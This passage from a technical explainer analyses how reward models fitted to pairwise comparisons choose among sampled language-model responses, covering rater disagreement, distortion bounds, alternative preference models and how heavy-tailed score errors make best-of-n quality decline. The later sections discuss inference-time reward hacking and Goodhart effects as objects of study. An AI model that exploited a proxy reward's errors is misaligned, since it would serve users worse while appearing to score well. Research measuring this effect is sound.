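Comparable rates for human raters are scarce because detecting a cycle requires verdicts on all three pairs, which typical training sets do not contain. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study that found cycles in real data, but neither reports how common cycles are among responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model closely fit the pairwise choices of Sun and Dance's workers, which is evidence against strong cycles in that translation task, though the data were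 too sparse to reveal weak ones.

Choices that follow several consistent orders can also look like one inconsistent order, because pooling them can produce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues this about language models' own choices among a fixed set of items. A model that allows for a mixture of orders can recover each one separately. The three readers of letters A, B and C are the simplest case of such a mixture.

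### Raters who disagree

Pooling can mislead a selector even when there are only two responses and a cycle is impossible. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer letter A by 3 logits and 40% prefer letter B by 10 logits. If each rater follows Bradley-Terry, then

P(A beats B) = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.57,

but B's average lead in quality is

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 logits.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives A a lead of 0.29 logits, so the selector returns A, at an average loss of 2.2 logits. More comparisons only increase confidence in this wrong choice.

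A's win rate barely depends on how strongly the minority prefers B, because a rater with a 10-logit preference for B already chooses it 99.995% of the time. If that preference were 100 logits, B's average lead would rise to 38.2 logits, but A's win rate would fall by only about 0.002 percentage points.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this problem as one of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they received. They prove that if comparisons cover all pairs equally often, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to another response. For a full round robin, this is again the ranking by number of wins. The result holds even if the verdicts don't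 follow Bradley-Terry, so it covers both the mixed raters and the cycle, in which all three Borda counts are equal.

If each rater ranks the responses in a fixed order, a response's Borda count is also its average percentile across raters. Converting quality to percentiles discards most of the information about very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

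Borda count can also fail to select a Condorcet winner. In an example by Liu and colleagues, two raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, and three raters rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each rival by three votes to two. But response 1 beats response 2 unanimously, so its average win rate is 70%, against 60% for response 3, and Borda count selects it. Removing response 2, which no rater ranks first, would make response 3 the winner.

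Even when raters disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by average quality, under mild additional conditions, if raters' deviations from the average have the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. These assumptions are plausible when raters differ mainly through random misjudgement, but the first fails when one response divides raters more than another.

Judging whether B is the better letter by averaging the logits assumes that a logit is worth the same to everyone. But logits measure how reliably a rater would choose one letter over the other, and a decisive rater may have no more at stake than a hesitant one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. When a selector serves one user, average quality is only a substitute for knowing which group that user belongs to.

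### The worst-case loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the loss can be. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and compares responses according to a Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of preferring one response to another are β times the difference in their utilities, so they are at most β. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations of raters, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

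If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses, however many raters take part. For Borda count, and so for a fitted Bradley-Terry model, the distortion is at most D². For large β, it lies between about β and β²/4.

| Largest gap β | Best possible guarantee, D | Upper bound for Borda count, D² |
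|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 logits | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 logits | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. At β = 10, suppose that 4.8% of raters value response A at 10 logits and every other response at 0. The other 95.2% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1 logits. Raters in the minority nearly always choose A, while those in the majority choose it about 47.5% of the time. The two effects cancel, so every response wins half its comparisons with every other. But A's average value is 0.48 logits, about five times the 0.095 average of each other response. No method that uses only one verdict per rater can identify A, because the data would look the same if any other response had been in A's place.

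The loss grows with the strength of the minority's preference because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens. Near zero, each extra logit adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of winning. At that rate, a lead of 10 logits would add 250 points, but the chance can rise by at most 50. A minority preference of 10 logits therefore has a fifth of the effect on the win rate that it would have if the curve didn't flatten.

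The losses can be far worse when the selector's options are restricted. Developers who train a language model on a reward usually limit how far it may move from the original model, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of a fitted reward can grow exponentially in β under such a limit. Sampling imposes a similar restriction, since the selector can return only responses in the batch.

Their construction also applies to a batch. Suppose almost all raters value response X at 1 logit, Y at 0 and Z at 10, but one rater in 5,000 values Y at 10 and both X and Z at 0. X then beats Z in 0.022% of comparisons, and Y beats Z in 0.025%. If nearly all the training comparisons involve Z, the fitted reward scores Y above X. When a batch contains X and Y but not Z, Y is returned, although its average value is 0.002 logits and X's is about 1. Ordinary data would look very different, because the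 example needs Z to be about 22,000 times as common in the comparisons as X or Y. More generally, when raters disagree, a response's score depends on which other responses they compared it with.

These bounds describe worst cases, not typical losses. They also do not rule out doing better with many comparisons from the same person, because a Bradley-Terry model fit to one person's judgements would recover their utilities up to a constant. Records of who made each judgement are therefore valuable, although most reward models do not use them.

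### What the alternatives return

A *general preference model* predicts the chance that one response beats another without assuming that a single score lies behind it. The obvious design reads two responses together, which requires 2,016 evaluations for all pairs of 64 letters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead give each response a vector, so 64 evaluations are enough. In the simplest version, response i has two coordinates, x_i and y_i, and its log-odds of beating response j are

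s(i, j) = x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

If every response has the same y, only the difference in x matters, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, give log-odds of 0.69 that each response is preferred to the next one around the circle, which reproduces the cycle with 67% majorities.

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences by ranking responses on different criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score, predicted 50% to 63%. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 67%, though the abstract compares the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing.

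Predicting a cycle doesn't determine which response to return. For training, Zhang and colleagues rate each response by its average log-odds against the other samples. In the symmetric cycle, those averages are all zero, so the responses tie.

*Nash learning* returns a probability distribution over responses, because there may be no single best response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed it as a way to train language models. It treats selection as a game in which two players each choose a response and the raters' preference decides the winner. The solution is a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that this solution is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and that the response is then the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, the solution mixes at least three responses, all from the top group.

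For the symmetric cycle, the solution returns A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. For the uneven cycle, it returns C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each, although the Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first. When A's main strength is a large win over B, C is the safer choice, because C beats A and loses to B only narrowly.

Nash learning also has the best possible distortion, D, even when it must stay close to the original language model. But it relies on the same pooled win rates as Borda count. With only letters A and B and the 60/40 split, A is the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning returns A every time.

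A *distributional reward model* estimates a range of values for each response instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one version that outputs a mean and a variance, and another that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. They tested both on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model was not told which standard applied to each pair. In the mean-and-variance version, the text accounted for 0.89 of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The drop shows that the raters were applying different standards.

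The selector can then avoid responses that some raters would strongly dislike. The researchers ranked responses by the 1st percentile of each distribution and tested this on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. The version with fixed values did so for 32.1% when it used the average and for 13.4% when it used the 1st percentile. Both ways of ranking gave 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, 2 points below the ordinary model.

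| Method | Symmetric cycle | A and B, raters split 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | Tie-break decides | A |
| General preference model, average log-odds | Tie-break decides | A |
| Nash learning | Each letter a third of the time | A |
| Distributional model, bottom 1% | Depends on the fitted distributions | Depends on the fitted distributions |
| Average of direct quality ratings | Depends on the strength of feeling | B |

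Only the last method reliably returns B, and it needs ratings, which people seem to give less consistently than comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank responses by average quality from pooled comparisons alone.

### How well a single score does

The argument for a single score is that cycles reduce accuracy only slightly. A score can correctly order two of the three pairs in a cyclic triple, so cycles at the rates found for GPT-4-Turbo force errors on only 1.3% to 2.8% of pairs. By comparison, two people disagreed on 30% to 40% of pairs in the studies of human agreement described earlier.

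Averaging verdicts over many prompts can also remove cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 language models in a round robin on AlpacaEval and found no cycle among their overall win rates. A Bradley-Terry ranking, adjusted for response length, had a rank correlation of 96.4% with human votes on Chatbot Arena. This supports a single score for whole models more than for responses to one prompt, where there is no averaging over prompts.

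General preference models have a modest advantage on ordinary data. On RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues' best version with an 8-billion-parameter base model scored 91.9%, and Bradley-Terry scored 90.6%. Bradley-Terry did slightly better than every version of their model on the reasoning problems. The overall gap was wider with a 2-billion-parameter base model, where their model scored 82.3% and Bradley-Terry 74.9%. These comparisons favour the general preference model a little, because the researchers tried four vector sizes and reported the best average.

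The gain largely disappeared when the models were used to train a chatbot. Training with the general preference model gave a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval in all twelve comparisons, but the responses were also longer. After an adjustment for length, training with the Bradley-Terry model did better in ten of the twelve.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* looks for cycles and near-ties in the training data, corrects or down-weights the suspect labels, and then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The cleaned labels agreed with human judgement on 93% of objective and 84% of subjective comparisons, compared with 81% and 76% for labels from human annotation alone. This cleaning helps if the cycles were mistakes, but it removes the evidence of disagreement if they came from groups of raters with different values.

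A reward model with high pairwise accuracy can still return the worse response when the stakes are unequal. In the 60/40 example, a score that puts A first predicts 57% of the verdicts, compared with 43% for a score that puts B first. A developer who chose between reward models by pairwise accuracy would therefore keep the one that returns A, the letter with the lower average quality.

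## What a reward model fitted to comparisons recovers

Even if a single score can represent quality, a developer has to estimate it from noisy comparisons. In a round robin, random errors in the verdicts on the 64 letters can put the wrong one first. A reward model is instead trained on thousands of comparisons between other responses, and the random errors in those labels largely cancel out. Scoring the same letter again gives the same score, so repetition cannot correct the error that remains.

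*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the training data. As the amount of data grows, a flexible enough model converges to the true probabilities if the data follow Bradley-Terry, and to the closest Bradley-Terry model otherwise. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed Bradley-Terry and 6.6 points when they did not.

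The paper also states that Bradley-Terry is the right model if, for a given prompt, the winning response is independent of the losing one. A response's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share among winners to its share among losers. A response that makes up 3% of winners and 1% of losers has a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1 logits. Independence fails if, for example, someone writes each winning response by editing the losing one.

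### Convergence with sparse data

A typical training response appears in only one comparison, so it isn't obvious that the fit converges at all. Sun and colleagues prove that it can. They assume that a language model has already converted each prompt and response into a list of k numbers, called an embedding, and that the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers. They also assume that very lopsided pairs are rare and that training comes close to the best possible fit. In the most favourable case they cover, the bound on the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks with the number of comparisons m roughly like

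m^(−2s/(2s + k)),

where s measures how smooth the reward function is.

The bound shrinks very slowly when k is large. For s = 2 and k = 100, the exponent is 1/26, so halving the bound takes about 67 million (2^26) times as many comparisons. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but not that a realistic number of comparisons is enough.

### Getting the order right

Selection uses only the order of the scores, so the fit does not have to recover the size of the gaps. Sun and colleagues call the weaker requirement *order consistency*: the learned reward must put any two responses in the same order as the true reward. Noisy labels need not prevent this. If raters favour the better response more than half the time in every pair, the order that agrees with the most labels in the long run is the true one. (Pooled raters with different tastes can break that premise.)

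The paper's formal guarantee is narrower because it applies only when the learned model disagrees with fewer than 15% of the labels. No model can achieve that in the long run when more than 15% of the labels are randomly wrong, and 28% to 30% are wrong in this way in the paper's default setting. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the guarantee.

If only the order of the responses matters, an ordinary classifier can replace Bradley-Terry. Each comparison becomes two training examples, with one response labelled "won" and the other labelled "lost". The classifier estimates a response's probability of winning without looking at its opponent, and the log-odds of that probability serve as the score. When opponents come from the same pool, a better response wins more often on average, so the true probabilities give the right order. This average win rate is the Borda count. If good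 responses mostly face other good responses, the classifier underrates them and the order may be wrong.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They generated responses to helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with three open models and a fine-tuned version of each. They used an existing reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, and simulated raters labelled up to 40,000 pairs with Bradley-Terry noise. Each fitted model then selected one of 500 responses to every test prompt.

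The classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley-Terry when 28% to 38% of labels were wrong. Bradley-Terry did as well or better when 5% to 14% were wrong, and clearly better below about 10%. At the default noise level, the classifiers did better at every training-set size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

Surprisingly, the classifiers did better on data that followed Bradley-Terry exactly. Sun and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that a response's average win rate varies less than its chance of beating a particular opponent, and is therefore easier to learn from noisy labels. The fitted models were small and used fixed embeddings, so the result may not hold for reward models made by retraining a whole language model.

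In the same experiments, training on comparisons between responses to different prompts improved selection, most of all when the two responses to one prompt were similar. When each training pair was the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, comparisons within a prompt often produced a reward model of little use. When each pair was the best and the worst, cross-prompt comparisons were hardly needed. Randomly drawn pairs had about the same average reward gap as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary training data may have the same weakness. But the simulated raters could compare any two texts by their scores, whereas a person may find it hard to say whether a good letter to a landlord is better than a good proof.

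### The missing zero point

The zero of the reward scale is arbitrary, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether all the letters are good or all are bad. When training compares only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own zero. Cross-prompt comparisons give all prompts a common zero, but it is still arbitrary. Jayasinghe and colleagues set the zero by convention, making the scores add up to zero, so the average response scores zero whatever its quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure. For example, a score of 3 for the best of the 64 letters does not show whether it is fit to send.

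The remedy is to collect different data. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject all the responses they are shown. Rejection becomes an extra option with a reward of exactly 0, and Luce's rule gives

P(choose i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ exp(R_j)).

When raters can reject both responses, a response's reward is its log-odds of being chosen over rejection, so a positive reward means that the response is acceptable for that prompt. For example, if two letters have rewards of 1 and −1, a rater picks the better one 67% of the time, picks the other 9% of the time and rejects both 24% of the time.

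The zero point is correct only if rejections stay in the data at their natural rate. Removing half of them to balance the dataset would raise every score by ln 2, or 0.69 logits. Some developers discard all rejections. For example, HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its developers excluded those cases before training.

Rho and Lee tested the method on a small simulated task in which a model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true quality on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 as the threshold for acceptability, and the reward model learned from 10,000 simulated choices. A false acceptance occurs when the reward model scores the selected response above 0 but its true quality is below 0. Under ordinary best-of-n, false acceptances rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, even though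 average quality improved, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a bad response that the reward model scores too high.

A known zero point is therefore not enough by itself, so Rho and Lee raise the threshold as the batch grows, from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32. They calibrate it on prompts for which the language model rarely writes an acceptable response. The program draws 16 samples, stops if the best one passes the threshold, and otherwise draws 16 more.

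| Method, up to 32 samples | False acceptances | Acceptable responses rejected | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold 0 | 210 | 74 | 0.486 |
| Two batches of 16, raised threshold | 63 | 548 | 0.466 |

The counts are out of 2,000 cases, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts. The stricter rule reduced false acceptances by 70%, but it rejected about three additional acceptable responses for each false acceptance it prevented. That may be a good trade for a customer-service chatbot that can pass the question to a person, but it is a poor one when the user would rather have a flawed letter than none.

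### How much one comparison reveals

The data also determine some gaps far more precisely than others. If the better response wins with probability p, one comparison provides Fisher information p(1 − p) about the gap. After K comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1 / √(K p(1 − p)).

| True lead (logits) | Chance that the better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 logits |
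|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 3,760 |

Measuring a reward gap of 5 logits takes about 38 times as many comparisons as measuring a gap near zero equally precisely, because the better response wins nearly every time and another win adds little information. The same factor appears in the convergence result of Sun and colleagues, where the error in the reward gap is about the error in the win probability p divided by p(1 − p). An error of 0.1 percentage points in p shifts the estimated gap by 0.004 logits when the true gap is zero and by 0.15 logits when it is 5.

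The closer two rewards are, the more comparisons it takes to establish their order. At a lead of 5 logits, a single comparison is nearly always enough. The best two of the 64 letters with evenly spread rewards are only 0.06 logits apart, so it would take about 2,900 direct comparisons for the majority to favour the better one with 95% probability.

When one response always beats another, the fitted gap between their rewards grows without limit, as it does for an unbeaten response in a round robin. Most training pairs are judged only once, so in almost every pair one response has always won. The fit stays finite because similar pairs have conflicting verdicts, the network cannot set each reward separately, or the developer stops training. A large gap between two scores may therefore reflect the training procedure more than the difference in quality.

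Developers can choose training pairs with these limits in mind. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Two nearly identical responses have even odds, but comparing them also reveals almost nothing about which features matter. In the paper's model, the information in a pair depends both on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other, and on how much the two responses differ in the features that the network's last layer uses. To minimise the joint uncertainty about the last layer's weights, they choose the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the total information, a classical criterion called D-optimality.

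The experiments used three language models and simulated raters, and retrained the reward model after each batch of 125 to 1,000 labels. Two versions of the D-optimal rule ranked 500 responses per prompt more accurately than six alternatives and selected better responses, with less variation between runs. The alternatives included choosing the pairs with the most even odds and those with the largest predicted gaps. Using smaller batches and retraining more often improved the results further.

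### Pairwise accuracy and the top few responses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues note that a fitted model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap between their scores is smaller than the true gap. Two letters chosen at random from the 64 differ by about 1.3 logits on average, while the best two differ by 0.06. An error of half a logit leaves most pairs in the right order but can easily reverse the order of those near the top.

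Pairs of top letters are also too few to affect average accuracy much. The 64 letters form 2,016 pairs, and only 10 of these are among the top five. A model that orders those five at random and every other pair correctly has an expected accuracy of 99.75%, yet it returns the best letter only one time in five. A model that reverses the order of the top eight has an accuracy of 98.6% and always returns the eighth-best letter. That letter's reward is 0.43 logits below the best letter's if rewards are evenly spread, but about 3 logits below on average if they are exponential with the same standard deviation, although the pairwise accuracy is identical.

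Noisy test labels almost completely obscure the difference. Suppose a developer compares a perfect model with the one that orders the top five at random, using randomly drawn pairs of letters with evenly spread rewards. The two models disagree on only 0.25% of pairs, and the raters' labels on those pairs are nearly random. The developer would need roughly 400,000 labelled pairs for the perfect model's expected advantage to be twice its standard error.

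A related problem is that few training pairs compare two excellent responses. If a developer draws both responses in a pair at random, only 1% of pairs contain two from the top tenth. Reward functions that differ only in how they order excellent responses then fit the training data almost equally well. Pukdee and colleagues measure this weakness with *connectivity*. For every two reward functions the model could learn, they divide the average squared disagreement about the reward gap within training pairs by the disagreement on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. When it is low, two reward functions can differ on the test responses in ways that barely show in the training pairs.

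Four reward models were trained on 10,000 comparisons each and tested on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. The margin in the table is the learned reward gap, which also matters because it takes more error to reverse a larger gap.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
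| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, and the two trained on safety-focused data did worst. Connectivity doesn't fully explain the ranking, since SHP had the highest connectivity but came second. With only four datasets, the experiment mainly shows that accuracy depends on how well the training pairs match the test pairs. None of these figures measures accuracy among the best responses to a prompt.

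### Training pairs made by best-of-n sampling

Many developers build training pairs by sampling N responses to a prompt and pairing the best with a rejected response, which is either the worst or a random one of the others. N is separate from n, the number of responses available at selection. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out which reward function these pairs induce when the best candidate is always chosen correctly.

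They begin with a simpler version, in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw, because winner and loser are then independent and Bradley-Terry holds exactly. The induced reward is again the logarithm of a response's share among winners divided by its share among losers. Let F be the response's quantile among everything the language model could write for the prompt. If each individual response is rare, the reward is, up to a constant,

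(N − 1) × ln F

when the rejected response is a random draw, and

(N − 1) × ln [F / (1 − F)]

when it is the worst of N separate draws.

Both formulas increase with F, so both put the responses in the right order. But the size of the gap between two rewards depends only on the responses' ranks, N and how the developer chose the rejected responses. For example, the best two of 64 responses have average quantiles of 64/65 and 63/65. With N = 16, the rewards at those quantiles differ by 0.24 logits if the rejected responses were random draws and by 10.6 logits if they were the worst of 16. These differences are the same whether the true gap is 0.06 logits or 9.6.

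The tail of the learned reward therefore doesn't show what the tail of true quality looks like. When rejected responses are chosen at random, the learned reward is always bounded with an endpoint exponent of 1, as in the uniform case. When the rejected response is the worst of N, the learned reward always has an exponential upper tail. Whether one response scores far above the rest depends mostly on how the developer collected the comparisons, rather than on how much better that response is.

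In practice, the rejected response comes from the same set of candidates as the best one. The winner is then better in every training pair, so an unrestricted fit would keep widening the reward gaps without limit. The paper proves that if the model's rewards are bounded, the fit approaches the corresponding fit with a separately drawn rejected response as N grows.

Raising N widens the gaps in the induced reward in proportion to N, which makes the order easier to learn. But it also lowers connectivity, because nearly every training pair includes one of the very best responses and few pairs compare middling ones. The paper therefore recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a simulation, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values with 8,192 or more training pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

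On UltraFeedback prompts, a larger N again helped when there were few training pairs. With more pairs, a small N matched a larger one but never did better. The model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as the one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but the N = 2 model needed half as many generated responses.

The advice to use a large N when labels are scarce depends on how much work each label takes. A knockout tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N candidates, or 15 for N = 16. The paper gives the figure as about log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the pairs with N = 2. A large N saves labelling effort only if a rater can pick the best of many candidates almost as quickly as the better of two, which is more plausible for images than for long texts.

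The induced gap between two responses grows with the share of candidates whose quality lies between them, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* calls the between mass. Developers should therefore generate many candidates that fall between the responses they need to tell apart. For safety, these are mediocre responses between harmful and acceptable ones, and for mathematics, they are nearly correct solutions.

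An experiment with N = 4 tested this by making candidates from one part of the quality range more or less common. On PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy improved most when low-scoring candidates became more common and fell substantially when high-scoring ones did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding high-scoring candidates also reduced accuracy, because most candidates were already strong and the test required telling correct solutions from plausible wrong ones.

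A selector that has to order the top few of 64 responses needs the opposite adjustment. By the same reasoning, its training candidates should include many near-best responses, to provide enough between mass at the top. The experiments do not test this, because they measured accuracy on ordinary pairs.

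## How errors in the score affect the response selected

A reward model's proxy score S has two parts:

S = R + ε,

where R is true quality and ε is the error. A larger batch raises the highest S. Whether the user gains depends on how much of the increase comes from R and how much from ε.

### Reading quality off the calibration curve

The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true quality of responses whose proxy score lies at quantile u among responses to the same prompt. If no two scores are tied, the expected quality of the response that best-of-n returns is

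∫₀¹ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Take one of the n responses, with a score at quantile u. Each of the other n − 1 responses scores lower with probability u, so this response wins with probability u^(n−1).
2. Its average quality is Q(u), and every quantile is equally likely. Its contribution to the expected quality of the winner is therefore the integral of Q(u) u^(n−1).
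3. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the contribution counts n times.

Gui and colleagues acknowledge that this identity builds on *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025). The factor n u^(n−1) is a weight that moves towards the top of the curve as n grows. The share of the weight above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 8% for 8 responses and 47% for 64.

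A few errors among the highest scores can ruin selection from a large batch. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1 and equals the score's quantile for 99% of responses, but that the top 1% of scores all belong to responses of quality 0. This reward model still orders 98% of pairs correctly. Under best-of-n, the selected response's average quality rises from 0.49 for a random draw to 0.81 at n = 9 or 10, then falls to 0.51 at n = 64 and 0.08 at n = 256.

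Gui and colleagues also derive the gain from adding one more response to a batch of n:

∫₀¹ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra response changes which response is selected only if it scores higher than the best so far. Expected quality then changes by the difference in Q between the two scores. The factor u^n (1 − u) is the probability that the first n responses all score below quantile u and the next one scores above it. This probability is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding a 65th response depends mostly on how Q changes around the 98.5th percentile.

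If the calibration curve Q rises throughout, every extra response helps on average. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, expected quality does the same as the batch size n grows, and the best n is the first at which an extra response stops helping. More generally, expected quality changes direction no more often than Q does. Khalaf and colleagues describe a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but under best-of-n the decline occurs only if Q falls somewhere.

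A test with small batches can miss such a downturn. If Q changes only in the top 0.1% of scores, expected quality changes by at most 6% of the quality range at n = 64, but by up to 98% at n = 4,096.

### Bounded quality and three kinds of error

Whether Q starts to fall depends on how responses get very high scores. A response can get one through high quality and a moderate error, or through low quality and a larger error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

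Suppose that each answer is either right, with quality 1, or wrong, with quality 0, and that half of the sampled answers are right. A right answer with score s has an error of s − 1, while a wrong answer with the same score has an error of s. The odds that an answer with score s is right are therefore the density of the error distribution at s − 1 divided by its density at s.

**Laplace error.** The density is proportional to exp(−|t|/b), where b is the scale. For b = 1 and any score above 1, the odds are

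exp(−(s − 1)) / exp(−s) = e,

or about 2.7 to 1, which means that the answer is right 73% of the time. The odds are the same at a score of 2 and a score of 20, so the calibration curve is flat at the top. About a third of all answers score above 1, so even a batch of 8 nearly always contains one. Sampling more answers then achieves almost nothing. The height of the plateau depends on the starting odds as well as on the scale. If only 10% of answers were right, the plateau would be at 23%.

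If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the odds are exp((2s − 1)/(2σ²)), which grow without limit as s rises. The share of right answers therefore approaches 100% as n grows, but slowly, because the highest score in a batch of n grows only like √(2 ln n).

If the errors follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, the share of errors above t falls like 1/t³. An error of 100 is then almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of whether the answer is right, and the odds return to their starting value of 1 to 1.

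In the table, all three error distributions have the standard deviation of the Laplace distribution above, 1.41. The percentages come from approximate numerical calculation.

| Error | Right at n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 4,096 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 74% | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 76% | 71% | 56% | 50% |

A developer who tested only batches of 8 would rank the heavy-tailed reward model first, because most of its errors are small.

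Gui and colleagues prove the general result for any bounded quality, if the error is independent of quality. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls at very large errors. Among responses with extreme scores, the share at each quality level r is proportional to its original share times exp(λr). For Gaussian error, λ is infinite, so only responses at the maximum quality remain. For Laplace error with scale b, λ is 1/b, which favours better responses by a fixed amount. For heavy-tailed error, λ is zero, and the average quality of the selected response returns to that of a random draw.

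A choice under Luce's rule behaves like best-of-n with Gumbel error, whose upper tail falls exponentially with λ = 1. For letters with rewards spread evenly over 4 logits, the formula gives a plateau 3.07 logits above the bottom of the range. This plateau explains why one such choice among 64 letters averaged about 3 logits in the earlier result, and why choosing among 4,096 would hardly improve on it.

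When the error is Gaussian, selection keeps improving as more letters are sampled, but slowly. If a reward model scores the letters with a Gaussian error of 1 logit, the letter it returns is about 0.4 logits worse than the best one when there are 64 letters, and about 0.3 logits worse when there are 4,096. In a round robin, this gap fell from 0.17 to 0.02 logits over the same range.

When the score's error is heavy-tailed, there is a best batch size, n, and it can be small. For right-or-wrong answers, half of them right, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 when the error distribution has 1 degree of freedom, 11 when it has 3, and 22 to 24 when it has 5. These values were almost the same for error scales of 1 and 3, so the scale mainly affects how much selection gains at the best n.

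The same researchers simulated batches of n responses with evenly distributed quality, for n up to 512. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the quality of the selected response eventually fell as n grew, at every correlation they tested between score and quality (0.5 to 0.95). A higher correlation delayed the decline. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, it moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although by the theorem it must eventually return to the average.

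Even rare heavy-tailed errors change the average quality of the selected response in the limit of many samples. Suppose the error is Gaussian except for one response in 10,000, which receives a heavy-tailed error. As more responses are sampled, the highest scores eventually all belong to these mis-scored responses, and average quality returns to that of a random draw. At n = 64, however, the rare errors can change expected quality by at most 0.6% of its range. A test on a finite set of responses therefore cannot rule out a decline in larger batches.

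### Unbounded quality and catastrophic Goodhart

Many of the reward distributions considered so far, including the Gaussian and the exponential, have no maximum. The outcome then depends on how the upper tail of quality compares with the tail of the error.

The argument comes from work on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas (2023) model optimisation as accepting only responses whose score exceeds a threshold t, and study how average quality changes as t rises. Best-of-n is similar, with t near the score that one response in n exceeds.

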